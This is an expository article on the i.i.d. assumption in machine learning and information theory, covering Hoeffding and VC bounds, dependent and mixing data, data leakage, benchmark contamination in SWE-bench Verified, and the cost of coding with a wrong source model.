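# The i.i.d. assumption in machine learning and information theory, and how it fails under distribution shift

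## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what it guarantees

A collection of random quantities is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when all of them follow the same probability distribution and the values of some give no information about the others. In machine learning, the study of programs that fit their behaviour to data, most theorems about how a trained model will perform on new cases rely on this assumption, as does the common practice of holding back part of a data set to test the model. Textbook treatments of information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of compressing and transmitting data, also start from it. Real data often violate the assumption. When the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from its training data, the mismatch is called distribution shift.

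### One coin, many tosses

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance. Let X be 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The distribution of X gives the probability of each value, here θ for heads and 1 − θ for tails. A sample is a list of observed values, X₁ to Xₙ, and n tosses of one coin make an i.i.d. sample. The coin need not be fair, because "identically distributed" means only that θ is the same for every toss.

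What independence buys is multiplication. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so for a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ) = θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With θ = 0.6, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144.

In machine learning a toss becomes an example, usually a pair made of an input (a photograph) and a label ("cat"). P stands for the distribution behind the training data and Q for the distribution behind the data the model meets once deployed. Someone who calls the data i.i.d. is then usually making three claims in one breath:

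1. Independence: no example carries information about another.
2. A single source: every example in the sample comes from the same P.
3. Matching deployment: the cases met in use come from P as well, so Q = P.

Independence, identical distribution and a match with deployment can fail separately. If a clerk copies some rows of the record twice, the rows are no longer independent. If somebody swaps the coin at lunchtime for one with a different bias, the tosses are no longer identically distributed. If a gambler studies one coin all morning and then bets on a coin with a different bias in the afternoon, the morning's tosses are an i.i.d. sample but a poor basis for the bet. Inspecting the sample can't establish that it matches deployment, because that also depends on the data seen in deployment.

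### A coin of unknown bias

Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it presupposes that θ is known. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with θ = 0.3 and the other with θ = 0.9, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly without saying which kind it is. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.6. If it does, the coin is more likely to be the 0.9 kind, and the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.75. The tosses are therefore dependent for anyone who doesn't know which kind of coin was drawn, because each toss is evidence about the next.

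The order of the results still carries no information. Heads then tails has the same probability as tails then heads, 0.15. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the bag of coins shows that an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved that the bag of coins is in a sense the only way this can happen. For any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones there is some distribution μ over the possible biases such that

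Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

The sequence behaves as if θ were drawn once from μ and then used to generate i.i.d. tosses. (In the example, μ puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.9.) Later versions of the theorem cover other kinds of variables, with an unknown distribution replacing the unknown bias. The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If you draw both marbles from an urn containing one red and one green, the two draws are exchangeable, but the second always differs in color from the first, which is impossible under any mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

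Learning theory treats P as fixed but unknown, and de Finetti's theorem justifies this if we assume that the order of the examples is uninformative. That assumption has to cover future examples too. Shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet makes them exchangeable with one another, but not with next year's rows.

### From a test set to a guarantee

A loss is a number that scores a model's output on one example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model h, written R_P(h), is its expected loss on an example from P. With the 0–1 loss, this is the error rate. We can't compute the risk because we don't know P, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the model in a given class with the lowest empirical risk on the training sample. Its excess risk is the difference between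 the chosen model's risk and the lowest risk in the class. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, describes bounding this excess risk as one of the main goals of statistical learning theory.

So how far can an average on a sample stray from the risk? Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963, answered this for independent variables with bounded range. For a fixed model and losses between 0 and 1, the inequality is

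Pr(|empirical risk − R_P(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For a test set of 10,000 examples not used in training, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the measured error rate is within 1.36 percentage points of the true one, so if the model got 8% of the test set wrong, its risk under P is between 6.64% and 9.36%.

The calculation did not use the size of the model, the number of possible inputs, or anything about P. This generality makes the interval somewhat loose. For an error rate near 8%, the usual normal approximation gives a narrower one, about half a percentage point either way. The interval also shrinks slowly, since halving the margin takes four times the data.

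The calculation also requires the model to be fixed before the data are seen. Training picks the model after looking at the data. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the same sample then serves both to fit the model and to estimate its error, so a bound for one model chosen in advance no longer applies. For example, a model that memorised its training labels would have zero empirical risk on the training sample but could have any risk on other data.

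The standard repair is to ask for a bound that holds for every candidate at once. Suppose the class of candidates, H, contains |H| models. Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability that any particular one has a misleading average at 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound says that the probability of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the chance that any model in the class misleads is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε gives a margin of

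√( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the size of the class enters only through its logarithm, searching is surprisingly cheap. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin goes from 1.36 points for one model to 2.30 points for a thousand and 2.96 for a million. Empirical risk minimisation inherits the guarantee. If every average in the class is within ε of its risk, the model with the lowest average has a risk at most 2ε above the best in the class: it can look better than it is by ε, and the best model can look worse than it is by ε.

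The formula breaks down for infinite classes, which include any class of models with real-valued parameters. But two classifiers that assign the same labels to n given points are interchangeable on those points, so we can count the distinct labellings a class can produce instead of counting its models. The VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. Beyond that size, the maximum number of labellings the class can produce no longer doubles with each new point and grows only polynomially. A hundred points have about 10³⁰ possible labellings, and a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most 166,751 of them. A similar guarantee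 therefore holds for an infinite class with finite VC dimension d, with a margin that shrinks roughly as √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

The VC dimension does not depend only on the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that take the sign of sin(ax). They have one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave with the right frequency can match any labeling of well-chosen points, however many there are.

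This part of the theory gives almost no useful numerical guarantees for modern neural networks. Zhao proves that networks of simple threshold units with p parameters have VC dimension of at most order p log p, which is useful when examples outnumber parameters. But many networks in practical use have far more parameters than examples and can fit randomly assigned labels, yet still do well on natural data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, call such bounds much too loose to be of practical value. The guarantee that practitioners actually use is the one for a fixed model evaluated on a fresh test set. It holds however complex the model is, but it depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

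### Where the proof uses each claim

Take a fixed model h, and let Lᵢ be its loss on example i.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the average of the Lᵢ and the expected value of that average, which equals R_P(h) only if the examples come from P. Nothing else in the argument requires the examples to share a distribution, and the general statement in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* requires only independent variables with known ranges. If each example had its own distribution, the average loss would concentrate just as quickly around the average of the risks under all those distributions. The bound would still be true, but it would describe a mixture of distributions on which the model may never be deployed.

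The usual proof relies mainly on independence. It bounds the expected value of the exponential of λ times the total deviation, for some positive λ. When the losses are independent, this expected value is a product of n factors, each at most exp(λ²/8). Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c) then bounds the chance of an average at least ε too high by exp(−λnε + nλ²/8), and choosing λ = 4ε turns this into exp(−2nε²). Including the chance of an average at least ε too low doubles the bound. Without the factorization, the exponent would not contain n. For example, if a test set consists of 10,000 copies of one photograph, the average loss is 0 or 1 whatever the risk, so the copies give no more information about the risk than a single photograph would.

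Independence also requires that the test examples carry no information about the model, which people forget more easily. If some of them leaked into training, h was not fixed before the test data arrived, and the bound for a single model does not apply. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested showed extensive, detailed knowledge of standard test sets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Milder reuse seems to do less damage than feared. They also cite a study that evaluated image classifiers on newly collected data, after researchers had spent years tuning models against the same public benchmark, and found that the ranking of the models had hardly changed.

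The union bound needs none of the three claims, since it holds for any events whatever. For infinite classes the proof does use two of them again. It imagines a second sample of the same size, a "ghost sample", and swaps randomly chosen examples between the real sample and the ghost. Because all the examples are independent and come from P, the swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged, and the proof can treat the difference between the two samples as a matter of coin flips. (For the swapping alone, exchangeability would be enough.)

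The derivation concerns R_P throughout and never assumes that the deployment distribution Q equals P. That assumption is needed only when someone uses R_P(h) to predict how the model will behave in use.

### When deployment data come from elsewhere

Suppose, then, that Q differs from P. The quantity of interest is R_Q(h), and one way to limit the damage is to measure how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance, d_TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. For losses between 0 and 1,

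|R_Q(h) − R_P(h)| ≤ d_TV(P, Q)

The proof is short. The difference in risk is the loss integrated against Q − P. Since P and Q both have total probability 1, subtracting ½ from the loss everywhere changes nothing, and the shifted loss never exceeds ½ in size. The integral is therefore at most half the total absolute difference between Q and P, which is another formula for the total variation distance. Xu uses this argument to compare the lowest achievable risks under two distributions, and the same steps work for any fixed model. (A related bound there uses the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that comes from coding theory, and can cover some unbounded losses.)

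A distance of 0.1 thus allows the error rate to change by up to 10 percentage points. Suppose 90% of deployment photographs come from P and 10% come from a new type of camera that P never included. In the worst case, the model is right on every photograph from P and wrong on every photograph from the new camera, so its error rate rises from 0 to 10%.

More data from P doesn't reduce the distance between P and Q. Say the model was wrong on 2% of the 10,000 test examples. Adding the sampling margin and the distance gives a ceiling on R_Q(h) of 2 + 1.36 + 10 = 13.36%. With a million test examples, the sampling margin drops to 0.14 points and the ceiling to 12.14%. The distance stays at 10 points because more photographs from the old cameras contain no information about the new one. More training data from P can lower R_P(h), but it doesn't change the distance either.

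The bound is only an upper limit, however, and often an unreasonably loose one. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in every deployment photograph, P and Q share no examples, the total variation distance is 1, and the bound allows any error rate. Nobody expects a practical system to fail here, but the theorems can't explain why it shouldn't. The rule "report the animal" and the rule "report the animal if the pixel is red, and the opposite animal if it is yellow" agree on every training example, and a network can represent both about equally easily. The i.i.d. guarantee covers both rules under P and doesn't determine which of them training will produce.

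Sculley and colleagues point out that when the training distribution P and the test distribution Q are the same, every correlation present in training reappears in testing. A model can therefore rely on accidental correlations as freely as causal ones, and its test score will still be accurate. Once the distributions differ, it matters which kind the model relies on, but the test score doesn't show this.

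### When the assumption is believable

The way data are sampled can guarantee the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose a hospital has a complete register of its past patients and draws records from it with a random number generator, putting each one back before the next draw. The records are then independent and come from a single source. That source also matches deployment, as long as the hospital applies its conclusions only to the register.

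Few data sets come about this way. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) estimated that a strict random sample of the United States population would cost several billion dollars and probably require suspending constitutional guarantees. Researchers usually have a convenience sample, the data most readily available. In Berk and Freedman's main example, an analyst surveys women living in a shelter for victims of domestic violence and treats them as a random sample of residents of all the shelters in the area over a year. Rates of family violence vary by season, and shelters differ in their catchment areas and admission rules, so the probability of entering the sample varies with time and place. Staff who have had trouble with one resident become reluctant to admit similar women later, so earlier cases influence which later cases appear. Analysts sometimes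 respond by defining an imaginary population, whatever population the data would be a random sample of. Berk and Freedman object that inferences to such a population are imaginary too.

They also measured one such failure in a simulated series of 100 decisions by probation officers. The chance of citing an offender was 0.50 right after a citation and 0.10 otherwise. The textbook formula gave a standard error of 0.038 for the citation rate, but the correct value was 0.058. The effective sample size was only about 40, meaning that the 100 decisions gave about as much information about the citation rate as 40 independent ones. In a variant where officers looked back over their last four cases, the formula's error was even larger, but the correlation between neighbouring decisions fell to about 0.12, low enough that an analyst would probably miss it.

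Berk and Freedman were writing about criminology, but Hoeffding's inequality requires the same assumptions in every field. Photographs scraped from the web and records from whichever hospitals agreed to share them are convenience samples too.

*Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, takes a more relaxed view. It calls the assumption reasonable and equates it with working on a clean, well-curated data set. Its example is a collection of cat and dog pictures that also contains some toads. The toads come from another distribution, repeated pictures break independence, and careful preparation of the data removes both. Experience lends this view some support, since Sculley and colleagues, who are otherwise severe about the assumption, grant that traditional systems have often violated it in deployment with only modest harm. The curation argument is a decent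 defence of independence and a single source, at least against flaws that a curator can see, though a curator would miss the probation officers' four-case memory. Curation does not make the training data match deployment, and it can widen the gap. Deleting the toads changes the training distribution P but not the deployment distribution Q, so if users will photograph whatever animals they find in their gardens, the cleaned data set is further from deployment than the original was.

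## Dependent examples

Suppose every example comes from P, but some examples carry information about others. The average loss on a test set is still centred on the risk, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are related. What dependence changes is how far the average strays from that centre. For n losses with the same variance σ²,

Var(average loss) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

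where r is the mean correlation over all pairs of different examples. For independent examples r is 0 and the bracket is 1. Otherwise the bracket is the factor by which the variance rises, and n divided by it is the effective sample size. Because n − 1 multiplies r, correlations that nobody would notice can matter a great deal. With 10,000 examples, a mean correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance.

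### Ten thousand examples that count as fewer

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 patient records, 100 from each of 100 hospitals. Records from different hospitals are independent, but losses on records from the same hospital have correlation 0.05. Because each record shares its hospital with 99 others, the variance of the average loss is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what it would be if all the records were independent, and the effective sample size is about 1,680. For a model with an error rate near 8%, the 95% margin of error grows from half a percentage point to 1.3 points.

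Adding records from the same hospitals does little to increase the effective sample size. With 100 hospitals and a correlation of 0.05, it cannot exceed 100/0.05 = 2,000, and even a million records would only bring it to 1,996. Spreading the original 10,000 records over 1,000 hospitals, with ten from each, would raise it to about 6,900.

When data arrive in order, each example usually depends on earlier ones. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise. If neighbours have correlation 0.9, values k steps apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ. Over a long series the variance factor is 1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 19, so 10,000 hourly losses estimate the mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.3 points.

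### Mixing and blocks

These calculations give the precision of one average. A guarantee like Hoeffding's needs full independence, which is stronger than zero correlation. The usual substitute for independence is mixing, which means that dependence fades as examples get further apart in time.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* studies stationary sequences that satisfy a form of mixing called β-mixing. Each possible history of the sequence up to now can change the probabilities of events at least k steps ahead. The coefficient β(k) is the largest such change for each history, averaged over histories. The sequence is β-mixing if β(k) goes to 0 as k grows.

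The coin drawn from a bag fails this test, because its first toss is as informative about the thousandth as about the second. The sequence is not ergodic. However many times the coin is tossed, its long-run average settles at 0.3 or 0.9, depending on which coin was drawn, and not at the bag's average of 0.6.

For sequences that do mix, Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, found a way to reuse the i.i.d. theory:

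1. Cut the n examples into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, and set every other block aside.
2. The μ blocks that remain have gaps of a examples between them, so they are nearly independent. Replace them with imaginary blocks that have the same distribution inside but are exactly independent of one another. For any quantity between 0 and 1 computed from the blocks, the swap changes the expected value by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
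3. Apply the i.i.d. theory, counting each block as a single observation.
4. Treat the blocks set aside in the same way, and combine the two halves with a union bound.

For a fixed model and losses between 0 and 1, Mohri and Rostamizadeh's version of the argument gives

Pr(R_P(h) − empirical risk > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a)

The number of blocks μ replaces n, and the last term accounts for the dependence that remains between blocks despite the gaps. Longer blocks reduce that term but also reduce μ.

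Blocking can make the margin much wider. For example, a machine might have two equally common states and keep its current state at each step with probability 0.95. States k steps apart then have correlation 0.9ᵏ, as in the autoregressive series, and β(k) is half of 0.9ᵏ. Cutting 10,000 examples into blocks of 100 gives μ = 50 and a dependence term of about 0.001. The margin at 95% confidence is then 19 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for independent examples. Blocks of 50 would be too short, since the dependence term alone would exceed 0.5. Putting the effective sample size of 526 straight into Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 5.3 points, but this isn't valid because the inequality assumes independent examples.

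Much of the gap comes from the choice of inequality. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* that dividing the sample size by the block length is correct only in the worst case, where the sequence repeats each example for a whole block. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's total, which is the same whether the examples in the block are identical or independent. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the total, so for moderate deviations of a single average, blocking does not weaken the bound even when the data are independent. Blocking is pessimistic, but *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) notes that the resulting bounds hold for any training algorithm.

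### When one slow trajectory is enough

Slow mixing can reduce estimation error, although blocking suggests that it always hurts. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Learning Without Mixing* for a system whose state follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise, with independent noise at each step, where a is estimated by least squares from a single trajectory of T steps. As a approaches 1 from below, the series mixes more slowly, but the estimation error, which is of order √((1 − |a|)/T), shrinks. At a = 1 the series doesn't mix at all, and the error is of order 1/T. Above 1 the state explodes, and the error falls exponentially with T.

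The coefficient is easier to estimate when a is large because old noise lingers in the state, making the state large compared with the new noise that blurs each observation of the rule. The standard large-sample formula for the error of the estimate, √((1 − a²)/T), gives 0.0044 for 10,000 steps with a = 0.9, and 0.01 for the same number of steps with a = 0, where the values are independent. So the series that was equivalent to only 526 independent examples for estimating its mean is equivalent to more than 10,000 for estimating its coefficient. Effective sample size depends on both the data set and the quantity being estimated, so it is a mistake to quote it without naming that quantity.

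*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) extends this beyond linear systems to least-squares regression for yₜ = f(xₜ) + noise along one trajectory. It proves that after an initial "burn-in" period, the excess risk shrinks at the i.i.d. rate, as if all T examples were independent. The theorem requires that the true function f belong to the class the learner searches, that the noise average zero given everything that came before, and that the process be mildly mixing. It also requires a technical condition that stops functions in the class from being large only on rare inputs.

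Without the requirement on f, dependence can again have its full effect on the error. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression on data from a Markov chain, a sequence whose next state depends only on the present one. The chain's mixing time is the number of steps after which the state's distribution is within total variation distance ¼ of its long-run distribution, wherever it started. If the noise may depend on the input, as it does when no linear rule is correct, then in the worst case every algorithm's error is larger than in the i.i.d. setting by a factor of the mixing time. The proof uses two chains that very probably produce identical data up to time T but have different best parameters. Keeping one example per mixing time and discarding the rest is nearly optimal in that setting.

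Ziemann and colleagues later qualified this conclusion. For squared error and a wide range of model classes, they showed that the main term depends on the actual variance of the accumulated noise, while the mixing time affects only terms that vanish faster. The two results are compatible because, in the worst case, dependence inflates that variance. *Learning from many trajectories* (2022) found that if the system can be restarted enough times, a learner does roughly as well as it would with independent examples.

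All of these results concern regression with squared error, and the general ones assume that the learner observes the process without influencing it. If an agent's actions change its later inputs, the process may not even be stationary.

### When the test set knows too much

Dependence among test examples widens the margin of error for a model's measured performance. If the test set depends on the training set, the measurement is biased, and a wider margin of error doesn't correct that. Data leakage occurs when a model receives information, during training or through its inputs, that it would not have in real use.

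Suppose a hospital has ten scans of each patient and randomly assigns 80% of all the scans to training and the rest to testing. The chance that a given test scan has no other scan of the same patient in the training set is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. If a patient's diagnosis is the same on every scan, a model can score well by recognising the patient's anatomy. The test then measures accuracy on new scans of patients the model was trained on. To measure accuracy on new patients, the hospital has to keep all of each patient's scans together in either the training set or the test set.

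Near-duplicates across the training and test sets also lower the measured error, but more directly. If 30% of the test examples have a near-copy in the training set and the model has memorised those copies, a true error rate of 20% is measured as 14%.

With time series, the usual mistake is to shuffle the data before splitting it. A random split puts observations from both before and after a test point in the training set, so the test measures how well a model fills gaps, when the real task is forecasting. In the autoregressive series with correlation 0.9, the best forecast from the past leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, but the best guess from both neighbours leaves only 10.5%. The squared error on a shuffled test could therefore be little more than half the error in actual forecasting. Splitting at a date avoids this, preferably with a gap long enough for the dependence to fade. *(β,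 ϖ)-stability for cross-validation and the choice of the number of folds* (2017) uses Yu's blocks to make training and test data approximately independent.

Leakage is common in published science. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) reports leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers, when it was last updated in May 2024. One review of 171 law papers found problems in 156, and one of 17 satellite imaging papers found that all of them used test sets that were not independent of the training data.

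These totals don't measure the error rate across science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Only some of the errors involve dependence between examples. Eighteen of the 41 entries mention duplicates, non-independence or temporal leakage, and others describe papers with no test set or models whose inputs included a proxy for the answer. But the errors can determine a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected four papers that had reported complex models beating logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, at predicting civil wars. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better in any of them.

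### Error bars for language models

Many tests of language models have the cluster problem because they include several questions about the same passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The usual squared standard error assumes independent questions. For every pair of questions in the same cluster, the clustered version adds the product of their two deviations from the mean score, divided by n². If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

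Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below follows from squaring the ratio of the two errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
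| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third of RACE-H's. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, so sampling each question ten times doesn't make the effective sample ten times larger. (Miller's threefold increase comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, attributes it to repeated sampling.) To compare two models, Miller advises taking the difference between their scores on each question, which cancels some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

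Clustering corrects the calculation of the error bar, but Miller's formulas still treat the questions as draws from the kind of hypothetical population that Berk and Freedman objected to. The formulas also can't be used to detect whether the questions were in the model's training data.

### A benchmark in the training data

Benchmark contamination is the leakage of test data into a model's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to report progress. Each task comes from a resolved problem report in one of 12 public Python repositories, and a model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests.

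OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to find information they could only have learned in training. All three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

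The audit also found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Some hidden tests require a particular function or parameter name that the task description does not include. A correct repair fails these tests unless it uses that name, which favors a model that has already seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included such a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

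This is strong evidence that contamination exists, but weaker evidence of how large it is. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of any model's score came from memorisation. The model asking the questions also had the correct fix, so its hints could have given too much away, though a second model checked the strongest cases for this. Still, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a modest amount of memorisation could account for that rise. Sampling error also matters. If the 12 repositories contributed equally and tasks from the same repository had a correlation of just 0.05, the 500 tasks would give only as much precision as about 165 independent ones, with a standard error of around 3 points.

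OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited that set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

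## Shannon's coding theorems and the cost of a wrong source model

The law of large numbers makes the average loss on independent test examples settle near the risk. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) applied the same law to the logarithm of a message's probability and derived a limit on how far the message can be compressed. A source is any random process that produces symbols, and a code translates those symbols into bits from which a receiver can recover them. The best code depends on the source's probabilities, and the theory also gives how many extra bits a code uses on average when it is designed for the wrong probabilities.

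### Entropy and typical sequences

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. Entropy, written H, is the expected surprisal:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Suppose a source emits independent binary symbols, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1. A 1 has a surprisal of 3.322 bits and a 0 has 0.152, so the entropy is H = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits per symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

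Independence makes the probability of a sequence a product, so its surprisal is a sum with one term per symbol. Dividing by n gives an average of n i.i.d. quantities, each with expected value H. By the law of large numbers, as n grows,

(1/n) log₂(1/Pr(x₁, …, xₙ)) → H

By the asymptotic equipartition property, when n is large, a sequence of n symbols from the source almost always has probability roughly 2⁻ⁿᴴ. Such sequences are called typical, and there can be only about 2ⁿᴴ of them, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A run of 1,000 symbols from this source is therefore almost certainly one of roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ typical sequences, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

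Typical sequences are only roughly equal in probability. The number of ones in 1,000 symbols has a standard deviation of 9.5, and each extra 1 adds 3.17 bits of surprisal, so the total commonly varies by 30 bits either way. Two typical sequences can therefore differ in probability by a factor of a billion. Only the surprisal per symbol is nearly constant, at 0.469 bits give or take 0.03, and this spread shrinks as 1/√n. The single most probable sequence, a thousand zeros, isn't typical because its surprisal is only 152 bits, or 0.152 bits per symbol.

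### From typical sequences to a code

An encoder can compress the source by numbering the typical sequences and sending the number. About 2⁵²² of the 1,000-symbol sequences have at most 119 ones, and their total probability is about 98%. For any of these, the encoder can send a flag bit followed by a 523-bit index. For any other sequence, it sends the opposite flag followed by the raw 1,000 bits. This code averages about 0.53 bits per symbol. With blocks of a million symbols, the same method averages about 0.473.

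No code can reliably compress below H bits per symbol in the long run. At 0.4 bits per symbol there are only 2^(0.4n) codewords, and each typical sequence has a probability near 2^(−0.469n), so the typical sequences that get a codeword have a total probability near 2^(−0.069n), which vanishes as n grows. By the source coding theorem, a negligible chance of failure is achievable at any rate above H but at no rate below it. Shannon showed that tolerating failures doesn't lower this limit for any fixed failure rate below 100%.

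Practical codes give common symbols short codewords. Shannon's example encodes four letters with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ as 0, 10, 110 and 111, which average 1.75 bits per letter, exactly the entropy. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each one ends. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that such codes must satisfy the Kraft inequality, which requires the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all codewords to be at most 1, where l is the length of each codeword. When the sum equals 1, the numbers 2⁻ˡ form a probability distribution, and the code is optimal for a source with that distribution. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing a model of the source.

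A codeword has a whole number of bits, so it can waste up to a bit per codeword. Arithmetic coding avoids most of this waste by encoding a long sequence as a unit. According to *Lossless Compression* (2025), a good implementation typically uses less than 2 bits more than the surprisal of the entire sequence.

### The source drifts and the code stays

If the four letters became equally common, Shannon's code would average 2.25 bits per letter, when a plain two-bit label for each letter would need only 2. The same thing happens to the binary source. Let P be the distribution the code was built for, with a 1 at probability 0.1, and let the source drift to a distribution Q with a 1 at probability 0.3. The code still spends 3.322 bits on a 1 and 0.152 on a 0, so it now costs

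0.3 × 3.322 + 0.7 × 0.152 = 1.103 bits per symbol

A million symbols that used to take 469,000 bits now take 1,103,000, and sending them uncompressed would take a million.

The cost has two parts. The entropy of the new source is 0.881 bits, which even a perfect code for Q would have to pay. The remaining 0.222 bits are the KL divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/P(x))

which is the expected number of extra bits per symbol paid for using the wrong code. So of the total rise of 0.634 bits, a new code could recover only about a third. The rest comes from the source having become harder to predict. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves the general version for arithmetic coding, where the expected length is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits.

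The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. But a shift can shorten the messages. If ones became rarer instead, with probability 0.05, the old code would use 0.311 bits per symbol, well below the 0.469 it was designed for. A new code would need only 0.286. The length of a message depends on the message and the code, whatever source produced it, which is a problem when likelihood is used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

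The bound from total variation distance doesn't apply to these code lengths, because it requires a bounded loss and surprisal has no upper limit. Suppose the designer had assumed that ones had probability 0.001. On the drifted source, that code would use 2.99 bits per symbol, of which 2.11 are KL divergence. In the reverse case, a code built for ones at 0.3 and used on a source with ones at 0.001 needs only 0.50 bits per symbol more than the entropy. The total variation distance per symbol is 0.299 in both cases. If P gives a symbol probability zero and Q produces it, the KL divergence is infinite, and the code has no codeword for that symbol.

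A fallback limits the extra bits that a wrong source model adds. The block code with the flag bit would send nearly every block from the drifted source raw, using 1,001 bits per thousand symbols instead of 1,103. Other codes need no source model in advance.

### Log loss is a code length

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Its log loss on a token is the surprisal of the token that actually came next. An arithmetic coder can use the model's probabilities directly, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the resulting code length as approximately the sum of these surprisals. Training on log loss therefore minimises the compressed length of the training text, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. (The equivalence assumes that the receiver already has the model. Otherwise, *Compression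 Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes, the bits needed to describe its parameters count too.)

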